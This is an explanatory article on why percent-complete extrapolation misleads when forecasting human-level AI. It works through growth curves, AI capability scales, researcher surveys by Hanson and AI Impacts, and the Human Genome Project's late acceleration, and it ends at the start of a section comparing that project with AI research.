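# Estimating how much of AI progress remains: why percent-complete figures mislead, and whether progress will speed up

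## What a percent-complete forecast assumes

Percent-complete extrapolation is a way of estimating how much time a project still needs from the share already complete and the time that share took. The forecaster assumes that the rest will go at the same average rate, so a project that is a tenth of the way to its goal after ten years has ninety years to go. People use this method for roadworks and dissertations, and some have used it for artificial intelligence (AI), where the goal is usually some version of human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across the tasks in question. The estimate's accuracy depends on facts about the project that the percentage leaves out.

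### The formula

Let t be the time already spent and f the fraction complete, which is the share of the distance from a starting point to a stated goal that the project has covered. The average rate so far is f/t. The distance left is 1 − f. Dividing the distance left by the rate gives

remaining time = t(1 − f)/f

With t = 10 years and f = 0.1, this comes to 10 × 0.9/0.1, or 90 years. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (HLAI is human-level AI) gives the same rule in words. It divides the years worked by the fraction covered to get the length of the whole project, then subtracts the years already worked. It applies this rule to researchers' answers, including some that the economist Robin Hanson collected.

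One of the surveys that AI Impacts used, from 2016, asked machine learning researchers to picture three levels of progress in their own area: A, where the area stood when they began working in it; B, where it stood at the time of the survey; and C, where it would have to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks studied there. The fraction complete is the distance from A to B divided by the distance from A to C. A respondent who gives a single percentage has therefore judged where all three points lie and how to measure the distances between them.

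When f is small, modest errors in it change the forecast a great deal. Suppose the project has run for ten years and the true fraction is somewhere between 8% and 12%, which is about as closely as anyone could hope to judge it. The formula gives 115 remaining years at 8% and 73 at 12%. Uncertainty about f alone therefore shifts the forecast by more than four decades, and any doubt about the method adds to that.

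### Three assumptions

Anyone who uses the formula assumes that the goal is fixed, the scale measures distance evenly, and the future rate will equal the past average.

A goal can move because people raise their standards or because they learn that it was further off than they thought. If the goal in the example turns out to be twice as far from the start, the fraction complete falls from 10% to 5% and the remaining time rises from 90 years to 190, although nothing about the work has changed. A related problem is that AI Impacts' respondents judged how close their own subfields were to human level, so a date for AI as a whole requires a rule for combining subfields. AI Impacts used the date at which the median subfield reaches human level, but conceded that people might count a system as general AI when only a few subfields had done so, and that some subfields important to general AI may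 not exist yet.

A percent-complete forecast also requires an even scale, which is less obvious. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, explains this requirement with temperature. Celsius is an interval scale, meaning that equal steps in the number stand for equal steps in the thing measured, so one degree is the same amount of "hotter" anywhere on the thermometer. Marks in a maths test do not work like that. Lewis points out that it would be absurd to call one pupil 50% better at maths than another because the first got six out of ten and the second four.

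A percentage complete requires only an interval scale, because it is one difference divided by another. For example, water being heated from 20 °C to 100 °C is a quarter of the way there at 40 °C. The fraction is the same in Fahrenheit, where the water has gone from 68 °F to 104 °F on its way to 212 °F, because changing units stretches every part of the scale equally. A change that stretches some parts of the scale more than others would alter the fraction, and therefore the forecast.

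AI Impacts states that its extrapolation assumes AI "progresses at the average rate that people have observed so far". It adds that some respondents saw progress speeding up or slowing down, and that if such a change continues, the true date will be earlier or later than the calculated one. The size of the difference depends on the shape of the progress curve.

### Shapes of progress

P(t) is the share of the goal that a project has reached after t years. Forecasters mostly argue about four possible shapes for its curve.

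Linear progress adds the same amount every year:

P(t) = rt

where r is the yearly gain. Laying a long fence with a crew of constant size comes close to it, and this is the one shape for which the formula above is exactly right.

Exponential progress multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so that each year's gain is larger than the last:

P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here P₀ is the starting amount and d is the doubling time. Savings at compound interest grow this way. A sum that grows by about 41% a year doubles every two years, so after ten years it is 32 times as large.

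With slowing progress each further step takes longer than the one before. Many formulas have this property, and a simple one is growth with the square root of time:

P(t) = c√t

where c is a constant. To double what it has achieved, such a project needs four times as long in total.

Sigmoid progress follows an S-shaped curve, also known as a logistic curve. It starts out nearly exponential, passes through a stretch that looks roughly straight, and then flattens towards a ceiling:

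P(t) = K/(1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, k sets how steep the curve is, and m is the time when progress reaches half the ceiling. The ceiling may differ from the goal, and if it is lower, the project never reaches the goal.

### Why forecasters use logarithmic scales

On an ordinary chart equal distances up the vertical axis stand for equal amounts: 10, 20, 30. On a logarithmic scale they stand for equal ratios: 10, 100, 1,000, or 1, 2, 4, 8. Exponential growth climbs by the same ratio in every equal period, so on a logarithmic scale it climbs by the same distance in every equal period, and that is a straight line. The algebra takes one step. Taking the base-2 logarithm of the exponential formula gives

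log₂ P(t) = log₂ P₀ + t/d

which is the equation of a line that rises by one unit, a single doubling, every d years. Readers who miss the labels on the axis can easily mistake such a line for steady, unspectacular progress. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, thought it worth reminding his readers, about a much-reproduced chart of AI progress, that its scale is logarithmic and a straight line on it therefore means exponential growth.

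The formula for remaining time works on any scale where progress follows a straight line over time. A forecaster who knows that a project grows exponentially can still use the formula by measuring the fraction complete in doublings. But a logarithmic scale has no zero, so the forecaster also has to know how much was in place at the start.

### The same ten percent on four curves

In the earlier example, a project is 10% complete after ten years. If progress is linear, 90 years remain. If the completed amount doubles every two years, the project reaches 20% in year 12, 40% in year 14 and 80% in year 16. Going from 10% to 100% is a tenfold increase, which takes about 3.32 doublings (log₂ 10), so about 6.6 years remain. If the completed amount grows with the square root of time, a tenfold increase takes 100 times the elapsed time, so the project finishes in year 1,000 and 990 years remain.

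A sigmoid can give many different completion dates. Suppose the project doubles every two years while it is far below its ceiling, and the ceiling is 10% above the goal. It would need about 13.3 more years to reach the goal, twice as long as on the exponential path.

| Path | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 12 | Years left after year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5% | 10% | 12% | 90 |
| Exponential, doubling every 2 years | 1.8% | 10% | 20% | 6.6 |
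| Sigmoid, ceiling 10% above the goal | 1.9% | 10% | 18.3% | 13.3 |
| Square root of time | 7.1% | 10% | 11% | 990 |

All four paths pass through the same point in year 10, so that point alone can't show which path a project is on. An earlier measurement would help. Progress of 7% in year 5 would rule out the exponential, and progress under 2% would rule out the straight line. Researchers in the surveys that AI Impacts used reported whether progress in their field had been speeding up or slowing down, which provides a rough version of this check. The exponential and the sigmoid are much harder to distinguish. Although one leaves twice as much time as the other, they differ in year 5 by a tenth of a percentage point, which no one could measure in a field of research.

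Using the current pace instead of the average only partly fixes the problem. On the exponential path, the project is gaining about 3.5 percentage points a year by year 10, compared with an average of one point a year since the start. At that pace, the rest would take 26 years. This is much closer to the true figure of 6.6 years than the 90 years the average gives, but it is still about four times too long. On the square-root path, the current pace gives 180 years, while the true figure is 990.

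Measuring progress in doublings works for the exponential case. The project must have started at about 0.3%, because five doublings brought it to 10%. Getting from 0.3% to 100% takes 8.3 doublings, and the project completed five in its first ten years. On that scale it is 60% complete, and t(1 − f)/f correctly gives 6.6 years remaining. Errors about the goal also matter less. If the goal is twice as far away, the linear forecast grows by 100 years, but the exponential forecast grows by only two, the time one doubling takes.

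### Two scales for AI

The choice of scale matters in practice for AI because the two best-known general measures of progress use very different scales. One is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced for the research non-profit METR. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR (2026) stresses that the time horizon represents how much serial human labour a model can replace at that success rate, not how long the model can work on its own.

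The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standardised tests) into one score, with more credit for doing well on harder tests. The score has arbitrary units and no maximum.

Epoch AI intends the ECI to have an even scale, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When it launched the index, it found that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. Steady progress on the ECI and exponential progress in the time horizon can therefore be the same development, and Lewis argues that charts of the two differ essentially only in the scale of the vertical axis.

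That transformation changes the percentage complete. If a goal is 40 ECI points above the starting model, and the current model has gained 20 of them in four years, then on the ECI the field is 50% of the way there and has four years to go. By Epoch AI's rough conversion, the goal is a 256-fold increase in the time horizon, and the field has achieved a 16-fold increase so far. Measured in hours of human work, that is 6% of the distance, and the formula gives 64 more years.

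Even on a logarithmic scale, equal increases in the time horizon may not represent equal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The curve they fitted is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range differ little in difficulty for an AI, and it is close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis goes further and doubts that any existing measure, including the ECI, tracks AI capability in even steps, though he accepts that the measures are roughly right about which of two models is better. That isn't enough to calculate a percentage complete,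 which depends on how much better one model is than another.

Both measures also lack a defined endpoint, so a forecaster who wants a percentage has to choose a time horizon or ECI score to count as 100% and defend that choice.

To improve on the formula's estimate, a forecaster has to answer several questions. The first two are what dates researchers' own estimates of progress imply, and why a project that is one percent done may be nearly finished (the usual example is the Human Genome Project). The next are which inputs produced past progress and whether they can keep growing, how to convert a benchmark score into time, and why the last few percent can take longest. After that, they have to judge whether the trend is speeding up or about to flatten, whether research advances by accumulated effort or by breakthroughs, and how much AI will add to its own development. The forecaster can try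 the answers on a company's published figure for the share of its research that AI now leads.

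## Turning researchers' estimates of progress into dates

Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, began collecting percentage estimates of AI progress after attending the 2012 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which covers work applying probability theory to AI. He compared the talks with the field he remembered and guessed, in *AI Progress Estimate*, that this area had come 5–10% of the way to human-level abilities in about twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. Over thirty years, he thought progress had even slowed, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance. A few colleagues with twenty years in the field roughly agreed.

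### Hanson's survey

Until 2017 Hanson asked other researchers the same questions, mostly people he met at conferences and talks. He asked what fraction of the distance to human-level abilities their own subfield had covered in the last twenty years, and whether progress had sped up. The last column below gives t(1 − f)/f for each answer, with t = 20.

| Year | Respondent | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Implied date |
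|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 2392 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 2192 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | After 3990 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 2093 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years earlier | Not given | Already reached |
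| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | After 3990 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision processing | 5% | Slower | 2394 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 2195 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 2395 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 2395 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 2196 |
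| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 2396 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | Not given | After 5990 |

Hanson suspected that 5–10% was typical. If so, he argued, human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps a great many centuries. He called this an outside view, meaning a forecast based on the field's past record rather than on how researchers might solve the remaining problems. The formula gives 180 years at 10% and 380 at 5%, close to the two to four centuries in his book *The Age of Em* (2016).

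Hanson asked people with twenty years in a subfield because they had seen it at both the start and the end of the period, and because a common period makes the answers comparable. He also wanted them to judge their field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. In hindsight, one can always define an area in which progress has been great, and that would bias the survey towards successes. Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, told him in 2014 that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but that deeper question answering still had far to go. A survey of machine translation alone would have recorded the progress but missed how far question answering still had to go.

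Even so, the answers are rough. Cardie and Kautz both estimated progress on language, but their figures imply dates for human-level performance that are a century apart. Hanson also surveyed only about fifteen researchers, whom he happened to meet.

AI Impacts has published two accounts of how many of the surveyed researchers saw acceleration. In the older page, *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), the summary lists only one, in the slowest-moving subfield, but the table lists four: Dollar, Kelley, Kautz and Legault. When AI Impacts first published the page in December 2014, Dollar was the only one of the four who had answered, so it probably added the later answers to the table without updating the summary. The later page counts four answers of "faster", three of "the same" and two of "slower". That means 44% of those who gave an opinion saw acceleration, which is the figure to use.

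Kelley, Kautz and Legault all dated the speed-up to the few years before they answered, which puts its start between about 2011 and 2013. A change that recent barely shows up in a twenty-year average. Suppose language research covered 10% of the distance in the twenty years to 2016, and half of that in the last five. At the pace of those five years, one percentage point a year, the remaining 90% would take 90 years, compared with 180 at the twenty-year average.

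### The 2016 survey

Hanson's respondents all estimated progress over the previous twenty years, while respondents to the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers estimated progress since the year they began working in their area. AI Impacts dropped the answers of 100% or more, leaving 107 of 111. It converted each of these into a number of years with the same formula, then subtracted four to count from 2020.

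| Group | Answers | Median years from 2020 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's respondents | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| Machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 | 2052 |
| Narrower subfields | 70 | 44 | 2064 |

Hanson's respondents and those in the 2016 survey answered nearly the same question, but their medians differ by a factor of ten. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents thought progress in their subfield was accelerating.

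### What drives the spread

Respondents' experience matters most. After seeing the results in 2020, Hanson pointed out that he had surveyed only people with at least twenty years in a field, and suggested that AI Impacts apply the same limit. Doing so raised the median from 36 years to 142, which closes much of the gap, but only eight people qualified.

The formula's result depends heavily on how long the researcher has worked in the field. An answer of 11% from a researcher with five years' experience implies a wait of 40 years from 2016, or 36 from 2020, which is the median for the whole survey. A researcher with twenty years' experience would have to answer 33% to imply the same date. AI Impacts suggests two possible reasons why experienced researchers' answers imply longer waits. Most of the progress may have happened recently, or newer researchers may overestimate the progress they have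 seen.

Acceleration alone can give two researchers very different estimates, even if they agree about the field's past progress and its goal. Suppose a field's abilities double every five years, and call the present level 1 unit and human level 10. A newcomer arrived five years ago, when the field was at 0.5 units. It has since gained 0.5 of the 9.5 units it needed, or 5.3%, and the formula gives 90 more years. A veteran arrived twenty years ago, when the field was at a sixteenth of a unit. It has since gained 0.94 of the 9.94 units it needed, or 9.4%, and the formula gives 192 more years. The veteran reports the larger percentage but gets the later date. Both estimates are far too long, because at that doubling time the field would reach human level in about 17 years.

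In this example the veteran's wait is about twice the newcomer's. Faster doubling raises the ratio, but never above four, because the veteran has spent four times as long in the field. In the survey, the median wait counted from 2016 was about five times as long for the eight veterans as for people with under ten years' experience. Acceleration could explain much of that difference, and with so few veterans the rest could easily be chance. The newcomers' dates are the better guide if the recent pace continues or increases, though the veterans' longer average may be better if that pace was a temporary burst.

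The definition of the subfield has a smaller effect. People who answered for machine learning as a whole implied a date 12 years earlier than people who answered for a narrower subfield. AI Impacts found this surprising, since human-level performance across machine learning ought to require human-level performance in each part of it. The two groups' counts, 69 and 70, also add up to more than the 107 usable answers, so this comparison deserves less weight than the others. Differences in field probably matter more between the surveys than within one. Hanson's respondents included specialists in analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey named. If general AI needs those fields, surveys of machine learning researchers will tend to give dates that are too early.

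AI Impacts dropped answers of 100% or more because it wanted to know how much progress remained in fields below human level. That makes sense for a single field, but a median across subfields should include those already at human level, with zero years left. Restoring the four dropped answers would move the median down two places in a ranking of 111, which probably changes little. In a sample as small as Hanson's, two such answers out of fifteen would matter more.

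The estimated date depends heavily on the choice of the median subfield. If AI counted as human-level once the first subfield on Hanson's list reached that level, the date would fall before he began asking, because of constraint satisfaction. If every subfield had to reach it, the date would fall after the year 5990, because of Husfeldt's answer about explanation. No one has shown that general ability appears when the median subfield on such a list reaches human level.

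### Language and grasping since then

Enough time has passed to check some of the low estimates. At a constant rate, Cardie's 20% in 2013 would have grown to 33% by 2026, and Kautz's 10% in 2016 to 15%. Those figures are hard to defend now. The demonstration that most impressed Hanson in 2012 was a program that described short, simple videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true and 7.9% salient, meaning both relevant and worth mentioning. Ordinary chatbots now answer open-ended questions, translate, and summarise long documents. These abilities include much of what Norvig thought was still far off.

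Some researchers go much further and say that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists, defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% held this view, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. The poll is small and most respondents disagreed, but it would be strange for even a minority to hold this view if language were a third of the way to human level.

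Cardie and Kautz may well have been right that language was 10% or 20% of the way there when they answered. Most of the error may have come from the formula's assumption that the next decade would resemble the average of the previous two. Kautz had noticed progress accelerating, but the formula didn't account for that.

Robotic grasping is harder to judge. Dollar's answer of under 1% in 2014 implies less than 1.6% by 2026, but researchers expect much faster progress on related tasks. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The researchers gave machines at least an even chance of being able to fold laundry within ten years, and an even chance of being able to do the electrical wiring of a new home within 17. These are only forecasts, and folding laundry takes only part of what a human hand can do, so Dollar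 may have been right that most of the distance lay ahead. But his figure looks like a much less reliable guide to how long the rest will take.

The last answer that Hanson added to his post dates from September 2017.

### Asking for the date directly

Survey designers can ask respondents for a date instead of a percentage. Respondents can then allow for any acceleration they expect, which the formula leaves out, but nobody can check how they did so.

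The two methods gave very different dates at first. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled AI experts in 2012 and 2013, when Hanson was collecting his first answers. Their median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. The first date is more than three centuries earlier than the median date implied by Hanson's respondents, though the two polls asked different people.

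In the 2016 survey the same group answered both kinds of question, and the results matched exactly. The median respondent expected an even chance of human-level machine intelligence within 40 years, by 2056, the same date AI Impacts got from the percentages. But the match depends on how the question is worded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that survey, also reports answers to a question about the full automation of labour, which the median respondent gave an even chance of happening within 100 years.

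AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times. The survey defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts combines the answers by fitting a probability curve to each respondent's forecasts and averaging the curves. This is why the 2016 survey's overall date is 2061 rather than the median respondent's 2056.

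| Survey | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of automating every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the most recent survey round, released in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported the round's forecast dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) and noted that the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 18 in eight years. If the 2016 forecast had been right, the wait would have fallen by only eight years. Researchers as a group have revised their forecasts roughly as they would if they had underestimated the pace of progress, but the change came almost entirely after 2022 and could also reflect a change of mood after ChatGPT.

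The 2042 date is also close to 2044, the date that newer researchers' percentages implied in 2016, but neither forecast can be checked yet.

Direct answers are at least as sensitive to wording as percentages. In the latest round, the forecasts for tasks and occupations were 56 years apart, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities, and asked the other half for the probabilities after fixed numbers of years. The first group gave machines an even chance of doing every task within 17 years, and the second within 34 years.

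The dates also depend on how the survey answers are analysed. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reworked the 2023 data, combining tasks with occupations and taking the median of the individual forecasts instead of their average. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He was unsure that the median was the better choice, and recommended reporting a range instead of a single year. Individual forecasts varied widely, with the middle half of respondents giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048.

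For its latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got a response rate of about 10%, Portfolio reported. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey drew its names from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite worry, that people who choose to work on AI tend to be optimistic about it. These biases may partly cancel out, but no one knows how large they are.

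### A checklist for collecting percentages

- Define human level by particular tests, and state whether it covers tasks or whole occupations.
- Describe each subfield as researchers would have described it at the start of the period, and include subfields that have since gone out of fashion.
- Give everyone the same starting year. If that is impossible, record how long each person has worked in the field and report newcomers and veterans separately.
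- Ask for the share covered at the start, the middle and the end of the period. "Faster" or "slower" can't go into a formula, but three figures can.
- Ask what scale respondents have in mind, since 10% of the distance in hours of human work may be more than half of it in doublings.
- Keep answers of 100% or more, and count those fields as having no years left.
- Calculate the date for the first subfield to reach human level, the median subfield and the last one, and publish all three.
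- Record how fast funding, staff and computing power grew over the same years, because Mark Xu and Carl Shulman object that Hanson's calculation leaves this growth out.
- Ask a random half of the respondents for a date before asking for a percentage, and the other half in the reverse order, to see whether one answer influences the other.
- Publish every individual answer along with the response rate, so that readers can see how much a median depends on a handful of people.

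## Why one percent done can mean nearly done

Three of Hanson's respondents said their subfields had come less than 1% of the way to human level, which the percent-complete formula converts to waits of about two thousand years or more. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argues that a project at 1% may be right on schedule. His main example is the Human Genome Project, which was publicly funded, began in 1990, and had 15 years to sequence human DNA, meaning to read its roughly three billion chemical letters, or bases.

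*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes biochemists who had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the genome and expected the rest to take a century or longer. In a later talk, Kurzweil (2007) says that scientists had finished 1% seven and a half years into the project, and sceptics took this as proof that it wasn't going to work. But 1% doubled seven times is more than 100%, and Kurzweil says that this is what happened. His book makes the same point with lily pads that double every few days, covering less than 1% of a lake when its owner leaves on holiday and all of it when he returns a few weeks later.

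### Counting doublings

If the fraction complete, f, has to double n times to reach the goal, then f × 2ⁿ = 1. Solving for n gives

doublings left = log₂(1/f)

and multiplying by the doubling time gives the time remaining. The last column of the table shows what the percent-complete formula would give after seven and a half years of work.

| Fraction complete | Doublings left | Years left if it doubles yearly | Years left at the average rate so far |
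|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 13.3 | About 75,000 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.6 | 743 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68 |

Kurzweil's figures are consistent with each other. Going from 0.01% to 1% is a hundredfold increase, and so is going from 1% to 100%. A project that starts at 0.01% has therefore completed half its doublings when it reaches 1%, and this project had used half its time by then. To finish in 15 years, the completed share had to double about every 13.5 months.

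An error in f matters little on this scale, and much less than an error in the doubling time, which cannot be inferred from the percentage. A project at 1% that doubles every ten years needs another 66 years, and one that has stopped growing will never finish. Kurzweil himself warns against applying exponentials too aggressively, as investors did during the internet bubble of 1997–2000.

### Was it really one percent?

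Strategic Genomics' *How much of the human genome has been sequenced?* describes a count of finished sequence that Jared Roach began as a graduate student. He calls it the only historical record of the Human Genome Project's progress that he knows of. "Finished" means no more than one error in 10,000 bases. JASON (1997), a group of scientists who advise the US government, used his count when it reviewed the project. It reported about 80 million bases in November 1997, or 2.7% of the genome, and 40 million of those were less than six months old.

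Most of the later figures come from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which led the US effort. Its *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998) gives 180 million bases for September 1998. Its March 1999 press release, *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*, gives 260 million. The 2000 figure comes from Walgate's *Public or private?*, and the last row uses the length Roach recorded in May 2004.

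| Date | Finished bases (millions) | Share of genome | Doubling time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 40 | 1.3% | – |
| November 1997 | 80 | 2.7% | 6 months |
| September 1998 | 180 | 6% | 9 months |
| March 1999 | 260 | 9% | 11 months |
| June 2000 | About 720 | 24% | 10 months |
| April 2003 | About 2,850 | 92% | 17 months |

Kurzweil's 1% is about right for early 1997. But the project officially started in October 1990, so seven and a half years in was April 1998, when the share was probably near 4%. His version therefore exaggerates the recovery by two doublings, but his reasoning still holds.

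His account of the sceptics is harder to confirm. Many scientists did doubt the project at its launch, as NHGRI acknowledged when the project finished, but opinion was more favourable at the halfway point. Nextgov's *DNA decoding draws competition* (1998) reported that the project had "proceeded exceedingly well" and was ahead of schedule. JASON found the remaining work sobering and wrote that most observers thought it would require significant advances in technology, but recommended improvements and did not call the project a failure.

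Nextgov could describe a project with 6% of the sequence as ahead of schedule because nobody had planned to finish half the sequence by the halfway point. The target for September 1998 was 80 million bases, mostly from other organisms. The project had sequenced more than three times that many, including the 180 million human bases.

### Why sequencing sped up

The project's first five-year plan dealt mainly with mapping, which means finding landmarks along the DNA that researchers can later use to put the sequenced pieces in order. Teams began pilot projects in human sequencing only in 1996, and as late as September 1998 NHGRI wrote that production sequencing had "begun only recently". The 1% therefore measured a stage that had barely started and didn't count the mapping that prepared for it.

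Falling prices made it sensible to leave most of the sequencing until late. JASON reported that European and Japanese laboratories had just sequenced a bacterium for slightly over $2 a base. At that price, the human genome would have cost about $6 billion, twice the project's entire budget. The project's best laboratories already sequenced at 50 cents a base in 1997, and the average in March 1999 was 20–30 cents. By November 2002 the price was under 9 cents, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research Goals*. At that price, the whole genome would cost less than $270 million.

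Much of the saving came from automation. The older machines separated DNA fragments in slabs of gel, which technicians had to prepare and run by hand. Newer machines used thin tubes called capillaries, which they could refill automatically. Both used the same chemistry, Sanger sequencing, so a series of engineering improvements achieved what most observers had thought would require a big advance. Oak Ridge National Laboratory likewise describes the gains after 1998 as incremental.

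Funders also put more money into sequencing. In 1997 the Department of Energy spent $29 million of its $78 million genome budget on production sequencing. In March 1999 NHGRI awarded $81.6 million to three sequencing groups, and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, made about $77 million available to its own centre for the next 12 months.

Competition was another factor. In May 1998 Celera Genomics, a private company, said that it would sequence the genome within three years at a tenth of the public project's cost. Four months later the public project brought its completion date forward from 2005 to the end of 2003. It also promised that by the end of 2001 it would finish a third of the genome and produce a "working draft", a less accurate version with gaps, that would bring the total covered to 90%. The draft was due at roughly the same time as Celera's sequence, according to The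 Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*. In March 1999 the project brought the draft's due date forward to spring 2000.

The people involved disagreed about how much Celera mattered. Robert Waterston, who ran one of the main sequencing centres, credited the acceleration to new machines and Celera's announcement, in a talk described in Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*. Francis Collins, NHGRI's director, said that Celera had merely "stirred the pot", according to California Healthline's *Federal Institute Raises Bar Again*. Collins had a reason to play down a rival, but the planning behind the 2003 date had taken a year and a half, so it began well before Celera's announcement. Celera probably sped up the draft more than the finished sequence.

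### Steady doubling or a planned scale-up?

Between May 1997 and April 2003, the finished share doubled about six times, or once every 11.6 months on average. In his talk, Kurzweil gives a range of 11 to 13 months for exponential trends of this kind. A forecaster using his method at 1% in early 1997 would therefore have predicted completion in late 2003, only a few months off. The percent-complete formula would have given more than 600 further years.

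The growth was much less smooth than that average suggests, with doubling times ranging from six months to nearly a year and a half. The doubling time also depends on what one counts. Including unfinished draft sequence, the total rose from about 16% of the genome (480 million bases) in March 1999 to 87% in June 2000, doubling every six months. Smaglik reported in *A Billion Base Pairs, Times Two* that the public project and Celera had announced their first billion bases within a month of each other. The public project reached its first billion in November 1999 and its second in March 2000. It then turned to closing gaps and correcting errors, and progress slowed.

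Capacity grew more steadily. JASON estimated the world's large-scale sequencing capacity at roughly 100 million bases a year in 1997, and by November 2002 the project alone exceeded 1,400 million a year. That is a 14-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings in five years. Over the same period the price fell from 50 cents a base to 9, which accounts for about 2.5 of those doublings. Higher spending would have to account for the other 1.3. The split is rough, because the 1997 price was the best available rather than the average, and some of the capacity went to other organisms. It still suggests that cheaper sequencing contributed more than bigger budgets, although some of the price fall came from working on a larger scale.

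The managers set output targets year by year rather than relying on a law of doubling. A plan held by Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists the targets for the Joint Genome Institute, the Department of Energy's sequencing centre: 40 million bases in 1999, 100 million in 2000, 150 million in 2001, and 200 million in both 2002 and 2003. The targets rose by 50 million a year from 2000 to 2002, then levelled off. Across the whole project, such plans added up to close to yearly doubling for six years.

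JASON's forecast was the more informative one at the time. JASON divided the number of bases still to be sequenced by the years left and found that the project needed to average 400 million a year. Alternatively, a capacity of 50 million a year in 1998 would have to double every 18 months for seven years. Anyone could then check whether budgets, prices and machines were on course to meet these targets. They were, since the doubling path reaches about 1,270 million bases a year in 2005 and the project passed that level in 2002.

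### What "complete" left out

At the draft announcement in June 2000, the project had mapped pieces covering 97% of the genome, sequenced 87% and finished 24%. With ten years already spent, the percent-complete formula gives under four months remaining from the first figure, 18 months from the second and 32 years from the third. The work actually took just under three more years. Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone* quoted a complaint that the point both teams had chosen to call completion was "wholly arbitrary".

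The goal had also changed. JASON quotes the original aim as "ultimately determining the complete sequence". By April 2003 the target was to sequence 95% of the gene-containing part of the genome, and the project had sequenced 99% of that part, according to NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003). Fewer than 400 gaps remained, in regions the machines of the time couldn't read reliably. NHGRI said closing them would require new technologies and individual research projects rather than industrial-scale sequencing.

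Those gaps contained few genes but a lot of DNA. In 2006 Strategic Genomics put the finished sequence at 2.86 billion bases, or 92.3% of the 3.1 billion that scientists had expected. Part of the shortfall was because the genome was slightly smaller than they had thought. The rest was in complex regions that the project had excluded from its scope. In the 22 months to March 2006 the count grew by less than seven million bases, about 0.2% of the genome.

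The Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published the remaining 8% or so of the human genome in 2022. Much of it consists of long, repetitive stretches. Machines in the 1990s read 700–800 bases at a time, too few to show where a fragment belongs in a long repeat. The consortium succeeded with newer machines that read far longer pieces. At 92%, the project had 0.12 doublings left, which would take about six weeks at one doubling a year, but the rest took 19 years. Other projects have stalled near the end for similar reasons.

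### Which of the conditions hold for AI

Kurzweil's inference worked for the first 92% because of several features of the genome project, and research towards human-level AI shares only some of them.

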